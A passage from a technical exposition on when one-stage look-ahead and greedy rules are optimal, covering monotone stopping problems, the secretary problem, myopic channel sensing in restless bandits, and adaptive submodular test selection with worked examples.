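The same proof shows why looking further ahead doesn't help. A k-stage look-ahead solves a version of the problem that ends k stages from now. That version is also monotone, so the one-stage rule solves it too. *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping* (2017) calls it remarkable that one rule is optimal for every horizon, since in most stopping problems the best rule changes as the end approaches.

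One-round Tiger is not monotone. After one growl, the one-stage comparison favours opening a door, which is why Cooper and Velasquez's "myopic" agent stopped too early. But if the agent listened again and heard a growl from the other side, its belief would return to even odds, and the comparison would favour listening.

### Selling with and without recall

Chow and Robbins illustrated the monotone case with a searcher who pays for each observation and, on stopping, receives the largest value seen so far. Ferguson describes the same problem as selling an asset. Suppose offers are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and each costs 2. If the best offer so far is m, another offer raises it by (100 − m)²/200 on average, which is more than 2 when m is below 80. Because the best offer so far never falls, the expected gain from another offer never rises, so the problem is monotone. The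 seller should therefore stop at the first offer of 80 or more. On average, this takes five offers, which cost 10 in total, and the accepted offer is 90, leaving a net reward of 80. Chow and Robbins proved that the expected net reward always equals the threshold when each offer costs the same.

If a rejected offer is gone for good, the one-stage rule compares the current offer with the average next offer minus its cost, which is 48. A seller following this rule would stop at an offer of 50, but would continue if they had gone on and received an offer of 10, so the problem is no longer monotone. Accepting the first offer above 48 earns only about 70. The best rule is still to wait for an offer of at least 80, because a seller who follows it never wants to go back to an earlier offer.

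A k-stage look-ahead approaches this threshold slowly. Irle (2006), in *A Forward Algorithm for Solving Optimal Stopping Problems*, gives a faster method. The first pass keeps only the situations in which the one-stage rule stops, here the offers of 48 or more. The second pass compares each of those offers with the expected reward for waiting until the next offer of 48 or more. This leaves a smaller set, and the process repeats.

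| Stages of look-ahead, or passes | Lowest offer accepted with k-stage look-ahead | Lowest offer accepted with Irle's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 59.5 | 70.2 |
| 3 | 65.7 | 78.4 |
| 4 | 69.6 | 79.9 |
| Best rule | 80 | 80 |

Each pass of Irle's method can skip any number of poor offers, whereas in a k-stage look-ahead each poor offer counts as one of the k stages. In a monotone problem, the first pass finds the best rule.

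### The secretary problem: interviews or candidates

In the secretary problem, a manager interviews applicants in random order and can rank each one only against those already seen. The manager must accept or reject each applicant immediately. The reward is 1 for hiring the best of all the applicants and 0 otherwise.

An applicant who is not the best so far cannot be the best overall. With 10 applicants, if the applicant at interview t is the best so far, the probability that this applicant is the best overall is t/10, the share of applicants already seen. The first applicant is always the best so far, so accepting that person wins with probability 0.1.

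The one-stage rule gives different results depending on what counts as a stage. Suppose a stage is one interview. After t interviews, the next applicant is the best so far with probability 1/(t + 1), and if so, is the best overall with probability (t + 1)/10. Continuing for one interview and then stopping therefore wins with probability 1/10 for every t. Accepting the first applicant also wins with probability 1/10, and the rule resolves ties by stopping, so the manager hires the first applicant. A manager who resolves the tie by continuing would reject the first applicant and take the next one who is the best so far, which wins with probability 0.283.

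Now suppose that a stage runs from one candidate to the next, where a candidate is an applicant who is the best so far. The next candidate after interview t appears at interview j with probability t/(j(j − 1)), and is the best overall with probability j/10. Multiplying these and adding over every later j gives the probability of winning by waiting for the next candidate and accepting that person:

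(t/10) × (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/9)

Accepting the current candidate wins with probability t/10, so the manager should accept when the sum in the second bracket is 1 or less. The sum is 1.329 at t = 3 and 0.996 at t = 4. The manager therefore rejects the first three applicants and accepts the first candidate after that.

Ferguson, in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, gives a formula for the probability of winning after rejecting a fixed number of applicants. With 10 applicants, it gives these results:

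| Applicants rejected at the start | Probability of hiring the best | Rule that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | One interview ahead |
| 1 | 0.283 | One interview ahead, continuing on ties |
| 2 | 0.366 | |
| 3 | 0.399 | One candidate ahead |
| 4 | 0.398 | |
| 5 | 0.373 | |

Rejecting the first three applicants is optimal. The problem is monotone if each stage is a candidate, because the sum only loses terms as t grows, but not if each stage is an interview, because the applicant after a candidate is usually not a candidate and accepting that person is worthless. Ferguson's chapter credits the mathematician Eugene Dynkin with making the problem monotone in 1963 by allowing the manager to stop only at candidates.

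Looking ahead by more interviews also works, but the look-ahead must cover five of them. If the third applicant is the best so far, accepting wins with probability 0.3. Rejecting this applicant wins with probability at most 0.285 if the search must end within four more interviews, and at most 0.328 if it must end within five.

The same method solves the more general problem of stopping on the last success in a series of independent trials with known success probabilities. The decision-maker adds up the odds of success, p/(1 − p), for the remaining trials and stops at the first success where the total is 1 or less. In the secretary problem, a success is a candidate.

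Changing the permitted stopping points does not always make one-stage look-ahead optimal. *On a Secretary Problem with Two Equal-Sized Pools of Candidates* (Ramsey, Kuchta and colleagues, 2026) studies a manager who sees two kinds of applicant in a random mixed order, can compare only applicants of the same kind, and wins by hiring the best of either kind. A candidate is an applicant who is the best so far of their kind. Suppose there are four applicants of each kind, and the manager has seen two of the first kind and none of the second. If the latest applicant is the better of the two, accepting wins with probability 0.5. Waiting to accept the next candidate wins with probability of about 0.31, because that candidate is usually the first applicant of the second kind, who is the best so far only because there is nobody to compare them with. The one-stage rule therefore accepts now. The best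 rule rejects the current applicant and wins with probability 0.62, because it can also pass over that weak next candidate and wait for a better one.

### Stopping too soon

In the simplest case where the one-stage rule fails, the payoffs are known, and stopping now gives 1, stopping at the next stage gives 0, and stopping at the stage after that gives 2. The one-stage rule compares 1 with 0 and stops. A two-stage look-ahead finds the 2. Ferguson's chapter also describes a one-time look-ahead rule, which finds the 2 by comparing stopping now with stopping at each fixed later time.

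In practice, monotonicity often fails because the decision-maker is still learning. Suppose a driver passes free parking spaces at random intervals on the way to a destination and cannot turn back. If the driver knows how common free spaces are, the one-stage rule is to park at the first free space where the chance of finding another before the destination is one half or less. Each later space is closer to the destination, so the problem is monotone and the rule is optimal.

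*Learning While Searching in the Continuous-Time Parking Problem* (Ankirchner, Bernburg and Thiel, 2026) studies a driver who does not know how common free spaces are and learns from the ones that appear. In one case, the driver starts 1 unit from the destination and initially expects about one space per unit. The one-stage rule accepts the first free space if it is within 0.879 of the destination, so it would accept one at 0.75. But if the driver passes up that space and soon finds another at 0.65, spaces seem more common, and the rule favours driving on. The rule is therefore not optimal, but it comes close. The best rule accepts the first space only within 0.837. For the second space, the limit is 0.619 under the one-stage rule and 0.602 under the best rule, and by the tenth the limits differ by only 0.001.

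The loss is also small in an example from *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, where even a two-stage look-ahead stops too soon. A statistician is estimating the average number of events per observation and wants to minimize the expected squared error of the estimate at stopping plus one millionth for each observation taken. The prior is a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate λ = 100, so the initial estimate is 0.01 and its expected squared error is 100 millionths.

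One observation lowers the expected squared error by 0.990 millionths and costs 1 millionth, so the one-stage rule stops without collecting any data. With probability 1/101, however, that observation would include at least one event. The event would roughly double both the estimate and the expected squared error, so further observations would be worth more than they cost. A two-stage look-ahead considers only one further observation, which would gain 0.93 millionths after its cost. Multiplied by 1/101, this gain is 0.0092 millionths, slightly less than the 0.0099 lost on the first observation, so the two-stage rule also stops.

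The "two-timer", which Ferguson attributes to A. Biesterfeld, considers plans that collect data until one time, then either stop or continue to a second. With times of 1 and 41, the plan is to make one observation, stop if it shows no events, and otherwise make 40 more. After an event, those 40 lower the expected total cost by about 16 millionths, which works out to 0.16 millionths on average. This easily exceeds the loss on the first observation, so the two-timer continues. A three-stage look-ahead would also continue, because two extra observations after an event are enough to offset that loss. The whole plan lowers the expected cost by only about 0.15 per cent.

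A single observation here is worth almost as much as it costs, unlike tests that have value only in combination. The one-time look-ahead rule, which considers only plans with a fixed number of observations, also stops. The gain comes from seeing the first result before deciding how much more data to collect.

A problem that is monotone with one stop can also lose that property when more stops are allowed. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (Ano, 2026) gives an example with two stops, where the reward is the sum of the two payoffs. The payoff is 0 at time 0 and 1 at time 1. A coin flip then determines whether the payoffs at times 2, 3 and 4 are 3, 1 and 0 or 0, 4 and 5. The problem is monotone with one stop. With two, the one-stage rule takes the 1 and then the best later payoff, for an average of 1 + (3 + 5)/2 = 5. Passing up the 1 and taking the best two later payoffs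 earns 4 or 9, an average of 6.5.

### Problems with no last stage

The proof of optimality needs a last stage to work back from. Ferguson's chapter gives a monotone problem that has no last stage, and the one-stage rule fails in it. Suppose a player owes 0.90 and can either pay it now or toss a coin. Heads cancels the debt, and successive tails raise it to 1.90, 3.90, 7.90 and so on. Tossing once more and then stopping gives an expected debt of 0.95 from a debt of 0.90, and 1.95 from a debt of 1.90. This comparison favours stopping at every stage, so a player who follows the one-stage rule pays 0.90 immediately.

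This is correct if the game has a last round. A player who tosses up to 10 times owes 1,023.90 with probability 1/1,024 and otherwise nothing, for an average of almost exactly 1. But if there is no last round, the player can keep tossing until the coin lands heads, which happens with probability 1, and owe nothing.

The one-stage rule is still optimal for a monotone problem with no last stage if the value of the finite problem approaches that of the endless one as the horizon grows. The coin game does not meet this condition, because its value is −0.90 for any finite number of rounds but 0 when the rounds are endless. Ferguson's chapter shows that the condition holds for the burglar and for the seller who can go back to earlier offers.

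## Choosing a radio channel: when the greedy choice is optimal

Many stopping problems call for at least a one-stage look-ahead. In one family of problems from radio engineering, however, the greedy rule is optimal, even though every choice affects what the decision-maker will know later. A device may transmit on someone else's frequency channel whenever the owner is silent. It can check only one channel at a time, so it has to guess which one is free.

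### The channel model

*Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multichannel Opportunistic Access* (Ahmad, Liu and colleagues, 2008) studies n channels, each either good or bad in every time slot. A good channel stays good in the next slot with probability p₁₁, and a bad one turns good with probability p₀₁. All channels have the same two probabilities but change independently. In each slot, the user senses one channel. If it is good, the user transmits and earns 1. If it is bad, the user earns 0 and waits for the next slot.

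The user sees only the sensed channel, so this is a POMDP. The belief is a list of n probabilities, where ω is the probability that a given channel is good. From one slot to the next, ω changes as follows:

- If the user sensed the channel and it was good, ω becomes p₁₁.
- If the user sensed the channel and it was bad, ω becomes p₀₁.
- If the user did not sense the channel, ω becomes ωp₁₁ + (1 − ω)p₀₁.

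These problems are restless bandits. In an ordinary bandit problem, the decision-maker repeatedly chooses among several options, and an option changes state only when chosen. In a restless bandit, the other options change too. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) traces the model to Peter Whittle's work in the late 1980s. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis later proved that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, even when the options change in a fully predictable way, so a fast exact method for all restless bandits is very unlikely to exist.

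### Staying on a good channel

The greedy user senses the channel with the highest ω. Suppose the channels are persistent, with p₁₁ = 0.8 and p₀₁ = 0.2. A channel that was good in the last slot has a belief of 0.8, the highest possible, so the user stays on it. A channel that was bad has a belief of 0.2, which rises to 0.32, 0.39 and 0.44 in the following slots and approaches 0.5. So when the current channel turns bad, the best alternative is the one the user left longest ago.

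Zhao, Krishnamachari and Liu (2007), in *On Myopic Sensing for Multi-Channel Opportunistic Access*, showed that this is true whenever p₁₁ is larger than p₀₁. The user cycles through the channels in a fixed order, moving on only when the current one is bad. The user doesn't need to do any arithmetic or know the exact probabilities, and the method still works if the probabilities drift, as long as p₁₁ stays larger than p₀₁.

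Suppose there are two channels, and in each slot a good channel stays good with probability 0.8 and a bad one turns good with probability 0.2. The greedy user then finds a good channel in 65 per cent of slots. A user who never switched would find one in 50 per cent, and a user who could see both channels would find one in 75 per cent. Adding channels raises the greedy user's rate only to about 71 per cent, because a channel left alone for a long time is good only half the time. Zhao and colleagues proved that the rate levels off quickly as channels are added, and concluded that radios need to sense several channels at once to benefit from a large number of them.

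If p₁₁ is smaller than p₀₁, each channel tends to alternate between good and bad, so the greedy user stays on a bad channel, which will probably be good next, and leaves a good one.

### Why greedy choice is optimal for persistent channels

Zhao and colleagues proved that the greedy rule is optimal for two channels and conjectured that it is optimal for any number. Ahmad and colleagues proved the conjecture when p₁₁ is at least p₀₁. Their result holds for a finite number of slots, for an infinite number of slots with discounting, and for the long-run average reward.

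Like the proof for monotone stopping problems, this one works backwards from the last slot. At each earlier slot, we assume that the greedy choice is optimal from the next slot on. A user can follow a list of channels, staying on the top one while it is good and moving it to the bottom when it is bad. The greedy rule does this with the channels listed from most to least likely to be good. We must show that putting a channel Y ahead of a channel X that is more likely to be good never helps.

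The expected total reward is linear in each channel's belief. The difference between the two orders is therefore (x − y), the gap between the two beliefs, multiplied by the difference in the extreme case where X is certainly good and Y certainly bad. Only that case needs checking. The hardest comparison is at the top of the list:

- With X first, the user earns 1 and stays on X, and the list becomes X, Y, then the others.
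- With Y first, the user earns 0 and moves Y to the bottom, and the list becomes X, the others, then Y.

The proof shows that having the bad channel Y next in line reduces the reward by at most 1. By the backward assumption, the list X, Y, others is at least as good as Y, X, others. The second list has the same circular order as X, others, Y, but starts one place earlier.

Two users walk round this circle and face the same channel states, with one starting a place behind the other. Each moves on after finding a bad channel. If the user behind finds one more bad channel than the user ahead, they meet and act identically from then on. Before they meet, the user behind has found no more bad channels than the other. The user behind can therefore end up at most one reward short of the user ahead, and the user who sensed X first has already earned that reward.

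The greedy channel's lead in immediate reward may be only 0.51 to 0.50, which is too small to meet the general condition for greedy choice to be optimal. A small lead is enough here because the possible future loss shrinks in proportion to it.

### Channels that alternate

If p₁₁ is smaller than p₀₁, the future loss can exceed 1, so the proof needs a different bound. The difference between two orders is still (x − y) multiplied by the difference in the extreme case, where sensing the good channel earns 1 now. All later rewards are worth at most γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). This is at most 1 when γ ≤ 1/2, so the greedy choice is then optimal for any number of channels. Ahmad and colleagues also proved that it is optimal for three channels at any discount factor.

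The greedy choice can fail to be optimal with four channels. One counterexample has p₀₁ = 0.9, p₁₁ = 0.1, no discounting and four slots left, with initial beliefs of 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The table compares the greedy choice with sensing the 0.98 channel first and then choosing greedily.

| Belief of the channel sensed first | Value of the last three slots if it is good | Value of the last three slots if it is bad | Total expected reward |
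|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (greedy) | 1.401 | 2.501 | 2.401863 |
| 0.98 | 1.401 | 2.506 | 2.402968 |

Almost every channel is good now, so almost every channel will be bad in the next slot, but a channel that is bad now will probably be good then. Finding a bad channel raises the value of the last three slots by 1.1, which is more than the 1 earned by finding a good channel. The user therefore does slightly better by choosing a channel that is slightly more likely to be bad.

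The greedy rule loses about 0.05 per cent. Looking two or three steps ahead doesn't help, because it also leads to the 0.99 channel. Only looking the full four steps ahead finds the better choice. With these numbers, the greedy choice beats the alternative again once γ falls below about 0.94.

The starting beliefs are also unusual, because every belief lies between 0.1 and 0.9 after one slot, so a value such as 0.97 can only come from outside information at the start. Ahmad and colleagues left open whether a counterexample exists when the user starts out knowing only the long-run frequencies. Zhao and colleagues found failures only when p₀₁ − p₁₁ was close to 1, and the losses were minimal and tended to shrink as the number of slots grew.

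### Sensing and earning in one action

In Tiger, the agent learns only by listening, which earns nothing. The radio user learns and earns with the same action, so it never has to spend a step only on gathering information. When channels are persistent, learning and earning also favor the same result, because a good result earns 1 and leaves the user with the best belief a channel can have, while a bad result earns nothing and leaves the worst.

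With alternating channels, immediate and future rewards conflict, because a channel that is bad now earns nothing but is more likely to be good in the next slot. Even so, the greedy rule loses very little in the counterexample, whereas a greedy agent in Tiger with a free "wait" action loses all the reward it could have earned. The radio user has no action that is certain to earn nothing, so a greedy user always gets some information. If the user could sense one channel while transmitting on another, the choice of which to sense would not affect the immediate reward, so the greedy rule could not guide it.

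### Errors in sensing

Real sensors make mistakes. *Structure and Optimality of the Myopic Policy in Opportunistic Access* (Zhao and Krishnamachari, 2008) studies a user who mistakes a good channel for a bad one with false-alarm probability ε and so misses a chance to transmit. The user may also mistake a bad channel for a good one, in which case the transmission fails. The receiver sends an acknowledgement only after a successful transmission, and the user updates its belief about the channels from the presence or absence of that acknowledgement alone.

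A missing acknowledgement no longer proves that the channel was bad. It lowers the belief from ω to εω/(εω + 1 − ω), and the channel then changes state as usual. The simple rotation survives for persistent channels if

ε < (1 − p₁₁)p₀₁ / (p₁₁(1 − p₀₁))

If a good channel stays good with probability 0.8 and a bad one becomes good with probability 0.2, the limit on the false alarm rate is 6.25 per cent. At this rate, a missing acknowledgement lowers a belief of 0.8 to 0.2, which becomes 0.32 in the next slot. This is also the lowest belief an unsensed channel can have. With more false alarms, a channel that has just failed can rank above one the user left earlier, so the user can no longer rely on the rotation and must track the beliefs. Greedy choice may then no longer be optimal.

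Below the limit, Zhao and Krishnamachari proved that greedy choice is optimal for two channels. It also matched the best policy in every test with three, four and five channels and random transition probabilities. *On Optimality of Myopic Sensing Policy with Imperfect Sensing* (2012) gives conditions under which greedy choice is optimal for any number of identical channels. Liu, Weber and colleagues proved in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Restless Bandits with Imperfect Observations* (2021) that greedy choice is optimal for identical persistent channels under a condition on the false-alarm rate, even if the transition probabilities change over time.

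The greedy choice is not always optimal when a user senses several channels per slot. Wang and Chen (2011) proved in *On the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multi-channel Opportunistic Access* that it is optimal in certain cases with two sensed channels, but constructed counterexamples for the general case.

### More than two states

A channel may also have several levels of quality. Ouyang and Teneketzis (2013), in *On The Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multi-State Channels*, found conditions under which greedy choice is still optimal. A better state now must make better states more likely next, and the rewards for different states must be far enough apart for the immediate gain to outweigh any later loss. In their five-state example, neighbouring rewards differ by 1, while the conditions require gaps of only about 0.05 to 0.78, depending on the pair of states. With two persistent states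 the gap is always large enough, so the theorem of Ahmad and colleagues is a special case. Wang (2016), in *Optimality of Myopic Policy for Restless Multiarmed Bandit with Imperfect Observation*, derived similar conditions for states that the user observes only through noisy measurements.

### Channels that differ

Niño-Mora notes that proofs of greedy optimality usually require identical options. A small example shows why. Channel A is good in each slot with probability 0.5, independently of other slots. Channel B, if good, stays good in the next slot with probability 0.95 and, if bad, turns good with probability 0.04, so it is good in about 44 per cent of slots in the long run. A greedy user who starts with these long-run probabilities as beliefs always chooses A and gets an average reward of 0.5 per slot.

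A better user tries B, stays on it while it is good, and returns to A when it turns bad. After seven slots on A, the user tries B again, although B then has only about a 24 per cent chance of being good. This earns about 0.65 per slot, or 29 per cent more. When the user finds B good, it stays good for 20 slots on average, whereas finding A good doesn't help predict the next slot. This difference cannot arise if the channels are identical.

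Wang, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *On Optimality of Myopic Policy for Restless Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, gave a condition that limits such differences. For persistent channels, identical or not, let δ be the largest value of p₁₁ − p₀₁. If the reward is the number of successful transmissions, greedy choice is optimal when γ is at most 1/(2δ). The reasoning is similar to that for alternating channels, but a lead in belief is now multiplied by at most δ in each slot, so the later rewards it can affect are worth at most γδ + (γδ)² + …. If δ is at most 0.5, greedy choice is optimal at any discount factor, and the false-alarm rate does not matter. Channel B has a δ of 0.91, so the guarantee covers only discount factors up to about 0.55.

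When greedy choice is not good enough, a common alternative is the Whittle index. A channel's index is the fixed reward for not sensing it that would make sensing and not sensing equally attractive. The user senses the channel with the highest index. In the example, A is equivalent to a fixed reward of 0.5. After B turns bad, the belief that it is good never rises above about 0.44 while the user is on A, but B's index is already above 0.5 when that belief reaches about 0.24. Each index depends on only one channel, so the computation does not grow exponentially with the number of channels.

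Whittle's index does not exist for every restless bandit and is not always optimal. In numerical experiments with channels that differed from one another, Liu and colleagues found that their approximate version was close to optimal even where they could not prove that the index exists. Niño-Mora describes a related index rule by Guha and colleagues that guarantees roughly half of the best possible average reward for persistent channels.

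Explicit look-ahead can also work. *Model Predictive Control is Almost Optimal for Restless Bandit* (2024) covers receding-horizon planning for many identical options whose states are all visible, when the decision-maker can choose only a limited share of them at each step. Channels seen only when chosen are still being studied. *Partially Observable Restless Bandits for Age-Optimal Scheduling over Markov Channels* (2026) uses them to model a controller that must keep information from several devices up to date.

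## Choosing tests and measurements: when one observation is worth nothing by itself

A radio user learns about a channel by using it, so every greedy choice brings some information. Doctors, engineers and scientists often need separate tests to get information, and they choose these tests one at a time. Each test has a price or uses up part of a budget, and the reward comes from the final decision. Choosing each test by its individual value can work well or fail badly, depending on how the results of some tests change the value of others.

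### What a test is worth

A mechanic believes that a fault is in the pump with probability 0.7 and in the valve with probability 0.3. Replacing the right part earns 1 and replacing the wrong one earns 0. Without a test, the mechanic replaces the pump and earns 0.7 on average. If a test identifies the faulty part correctly 80 per cent of the time, a mechanic who follows it earns 0.8, so the test is worth 0.1. This difference is the value of information:

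value of a test = average of the best expected reward after each result − best expected reward now

A test's value, before subtracting its price, is never negative, because the mechanic can ignore the result. It is positive only if some result would change the mechanic's decision.

A test gives no immediate reward, so a greedy mechanic never pays for one. A more useful rule treats a test's value of information as an immediate reward. For the mechanic, this is the one-stage look-ahead rule, which compares deciding now with testing once and then deciding. Whether the rule works depends largely on whether tests have diminishing returns, meaning that each one adds less when more results are already known.

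### Diminishing returns and the 63 per cent guarantee

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, studied problems in which a decision-maker picks k items from a list, one at a time. Each item has a hidden state that becomes visible only after the pick. A function f gives the value of the items picked so far. Let Δ(e | ψ) be the expected increase in f from picking item e after seeing the results ψ. Golovin and Krause call f adaptive submodular if

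Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the results in ψ and possibly more. In other words, the expected gain from an item never rises as the decision-maker learns more. If the expected gain is also never negative, the greedy policy, which always picks the item with the largest Δ, earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best policy earns with the same number of picks.

The reason is that each greedy pick closes, on average, at least a fixed share of the remaining gap to the best policy's expected total. Suppose the greedy policy has made some picks and is still behind. If it then ran the best policy from the beginning, it would catch up in expectation, because extra items never lower the expected value. The best policy makes at most k picks, and because of diminishing returns, no item is expected to add more later than it would now. So at least one item would add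 at least 1/k of the gap now, on average, and the greedy policy picks an item at least as good.

Each pick therefore leaves at most a fraction (1 − 1/k) of the remaining gap, so k picks leave at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap. This bound is 25 per cent for two picks and 35 per cent for ten, and approaches 1/e, about 37 per cent, as k grows. By the same argument, a greedy policy with twice as many picks as the best policy achieves at least 86 per cent of that policy's value.

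Even with poor estimates, the decision-maker is guaranteed a 39 per cent share if each pick has at least half the gain of the best available item.

Golovin and Krause prove that diagnosis with error-free tests meets the conditions if f is the prior probability of the illnesses ruled out. With eight equally likely illnesses, a test that splits them four and four rules out half of the probability, while a test for a single illness rules out 22 per cent on average. If tests that split the list evenly are available, the greedy doctor halves it each time and finds the illness in three tests.

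### Placing two sensors

An engineer has two sensors to monitor a strip of 12 cells. A sensor covers cells 1 to 6 at location A, cells 7 to 12 at B, and cells 3 to 10 at C. Each sensor works with probability 0.8, independently of the other, and the engineer finds out whether the first works before placing the second.

| Location | Expected gain as first sensor | Expected gain if C works | Expected gain if C fails |
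|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| B | 4.8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| C | 6.4 | – | – |

The greedy engineer starts with C and then uses A or B, covering 6.4 + 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 4.8 = 8.64 cells on average. The best policy starts with A, then adds B if A works or C if A fails, covering 4.8 + 0.8 × 4.8 + 0.2 × 6.4 = 9.92 cells on average. The greedy engineer gets 87 per cent of this, above the 75 per cent guaranteed for two picks. Planning both placements together finds the best policy.

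Diminishing returns also give an upper limit on what any policy can achieve. The expected coverage of two sensors cannot exceed the sum of the two largest gains in the first column, 6.4 + 4.8 = 11.2. The engineer therefore knows, without finding the best policy, that the greedy result is at least 77 per cent of the best. The same property saves computation, because an item's gain never rises and a program can skip any item whose earlier gain is below the best current gain found so far. This made the greedy algorithm roughly 4 to 40 times faster on two sensor-selection problems that Golovin and Krause tested.

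Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimal value above 1 − 1/e for every problem of this kind. This limit applies to look-ahead of any fixed depth, although looking two steps ahead can do better in particular cases, as it does for the engineer.

Some tests have to run in batches. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni, 2019) describes a policy that sees results only at the end of each batch and still guarantees almost the same 63 per cent. The number of batches grows only with the product of the logarithms of k and the number of items. The batches have to vary in size, since a policy with large batches of a fixed size can do much worse.

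### Reaching a target at the lowest cost

Greedy choice can be suboptimal even with diminishing returns, and its guarantee changes if the goal is to reach a target value as cheaply as possible. Golovin and Krause published a bound for this problem that would make greedy choice optimal whenever f takes whole-number values and the target is 1. Harris and Nagarajan (2024) disproved the bound in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* with a counterexample that has four tests. The 63 per cent guarantee is for a different problem and still holds.

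In one example, a tester needs one positive result. Each of four hidden components is active with probability 0.278. Test a is positive if component 1 or 2 is active, test b if 3 or 4 is, and test c if 1 or 3 is. These three tests each cost 1 and are positive with probability 0.479. Test d is always positive but costs 3.6.

Tests a, b and c look equally good at the start, and a tiny change in price would make c the only greedy choice. If c is negative, tests a and b each have only one component left that could be active, so each is positive with probability 0.278. The greedy order is c, a, b, d, which costs 2.88 on average. The best order is a, b, d, which costs 2.50 on average. It is cheaper because a negative result from a doesn't change the chance that b is positive.

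Looking two tests ahead would reveal the difference, because tests a and b together give a positive result with probability 0.73, while c and a do so with probability only 0.62. In this example greedy choice costs 15 per cent more than the best policy. Harris and Nagarajan used a computer search to find a larger example, where it costs 30 per cent more. Esfandiari and colleagues proved that the excess is at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items and the size of the target.

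### An item that reveals where the rewards are

Diminishing returns can fail when one result makes another item more attractive. If the engineer's sensors all came from one batch that either works or fails as a whole, seeing A work would raise B's expected gain from 4.8 to 6. The effect on greedy choice is small in this example, but it can be very large in others.

*Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (Fujii and Sakaue, 2019) gives an extreme case. A player can pick k items from a set of coins, boxes and one map. Each coin pays 1 + ε, where ε is small. The boxes come in M groups of k − 1. Every box in one randomly chosen group pays M, and all the other boxes are empty. The map pays 1 and shows which group has the money.

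With k = 10, M = 100 and ε = 0.1, there are 900 boxes. Each box has a 1 in 100 chance of containing 100, so its expected gain is 1, the same as the map's. The greedy player takes a coin worth 1.1 instead. Taking a coin gives no information about the boxes, so the player makes the same choice every time and has k(1 + ε) = 11 after ten picks. The best policy takes the map and then opens the nine full boxes, earning 1 + (k − 1)M = 901.

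The map raises the expected gain of the right boxes from 1 to 100, which breaks the condition for the guarantee. A two-step look-ahead solves the problem because the map followed by a full box earns 101, while two coins earn only 2.2. Increasing M can make the greedy player's share arbitrarily small. In active search, a chemist looking for useful compounds on a fixed budget faces a similar choice between collecting rewards now and learning where they are.

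Looking a little further ahead does not always help. Golovin and Krause describe "treasure hunting" problems in which the states of a group of items together encode the treasure's location. They prove, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, that the share of the best achievable reward any efficient algorithm can guarantee falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of items.

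Many real problems lie between these extremes, and Fujii and Sakaue measure how far a problem is from diminishing returns. For any plan, they multiply the expected reward from picking each item now by the chance that the plan picks it, and add up the results. They then divide this sum by the expected reward of the whole plan. The smallest such ratio, γ, is 1 if returns always diminish. Greedy choice gets at least a fraction 1 − e^(−γ) of the best plan's expected reward.

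In the map problem, γ is 10/901, which guarantees the greedy player about 1.1 per cent of the best reward. The player actually gets 1.2 per cent. In a milder case, exactly one of ten advertisements will reach a particular customer. The first has a 10 per cent chance of working, but if nine fail, the tenth is certain to work. Here γ is 0.55, which guarantees 42 per cent of the best reward. Fujii and Sakaue prove that γ is at least one half in a broad class of advertising problems like this one.

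### Three tests are worth something, but one or two are not

The map has a large value as soon as the player looks two steps ahead. When tests are weak, two steps can be too few. Suppose the mechanic has only one test, which is right 60 per cent of the time and can be repeated with independent errors. The odds that the pump is at fault start at 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and each result multiplies or divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

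The probability that the pump is at fault is still 0.609 after one result that points to the valve, and 0.509 after two. The mechanic would replace the pump whatever the results of one or two tests, so those tests are worth exactly 0. After three results in a row that point to the valve, the pump's probability falls to 0.409 and the mechanic switches to replacing the valve. The probability of this sequence is 0.7 × 0.4³ = 0.0448 if the pump is at fault and 0.3 × 0.6³ = 0.0648 if the valve is. Switching gains 0.0648 and loses 0.0448, so three tests are worth 0.02.

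At a price of 0.005 per test, a mechanic who looks only one or two tests ahead never starts testing. Running three tests would cost 0.015 and give a net gain of 0.005, but it is better to stop at the first result that supports the pump, because the remaining tests could not change the decision. This plan uses 1.68 tests on average, costs 0.0084 and gives a net gain of about 0.012. The Tiger problem with a free "wait" action has a similar structure, because a single growl is never enough to justify opening a door.

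The gain is much larger without the limit of three tests. The table shows how much the average reward, after paying for tests, exceeds the 0.7 that the mechanic earns by deciding immediately.

| Rule | When it stops | Average number of tests | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One- or two-test look-ahead | Immediately | 0 | 0 |
| Three-test look-ahead, planning again after each result | Pump leads by 1 result or valve by 5 | 4.3 | 0.055 |
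| Best rule | Pump leads by 4 results or valve by 8 | 21.2 | 0.114 |

The best rule is to keep testing until the mechanic is about 92 per cent sure which part is faulty. A three-test look-ahead correctly starts testing but stops after a single result pointing to the pump, because changing the decision would then take four results pointing the other way.

### Judging tests by their average value

Researchers call this pattern an S-curve because, as a set of measurements grows, its value stays flat, then rises, then levels off. The value to the mechanic of a fixed number of tests, before subtracting their cost, is as follows.

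| Tests | Value of all the tests | Value per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0067 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.0080 |
| 7 | 0.059 | 0.0084 |
| 11 | 0.090 | 0.0082 |

Warren Powell's reading list *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient* describes a policy called the knowledge gradient, which always makes the measurement that would be most valuable if it were the last. This can work poorly on an S-curve. A modified version, KG(*), considers repeating a measurement any number of times and uses the highest average value per measurement. The mechanic's average is highest at seven tests, at 0.0084. This is above the price of 0.005, so a mechanic using this rule would start testing.

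Frazier and Powell (2010) proposed the modified policy in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, where they studied how to divide a measurement budget when choosing the best of several alternatives. They found that with many identical alternatives, ignoring some completely is often better than measuring all of them equally.

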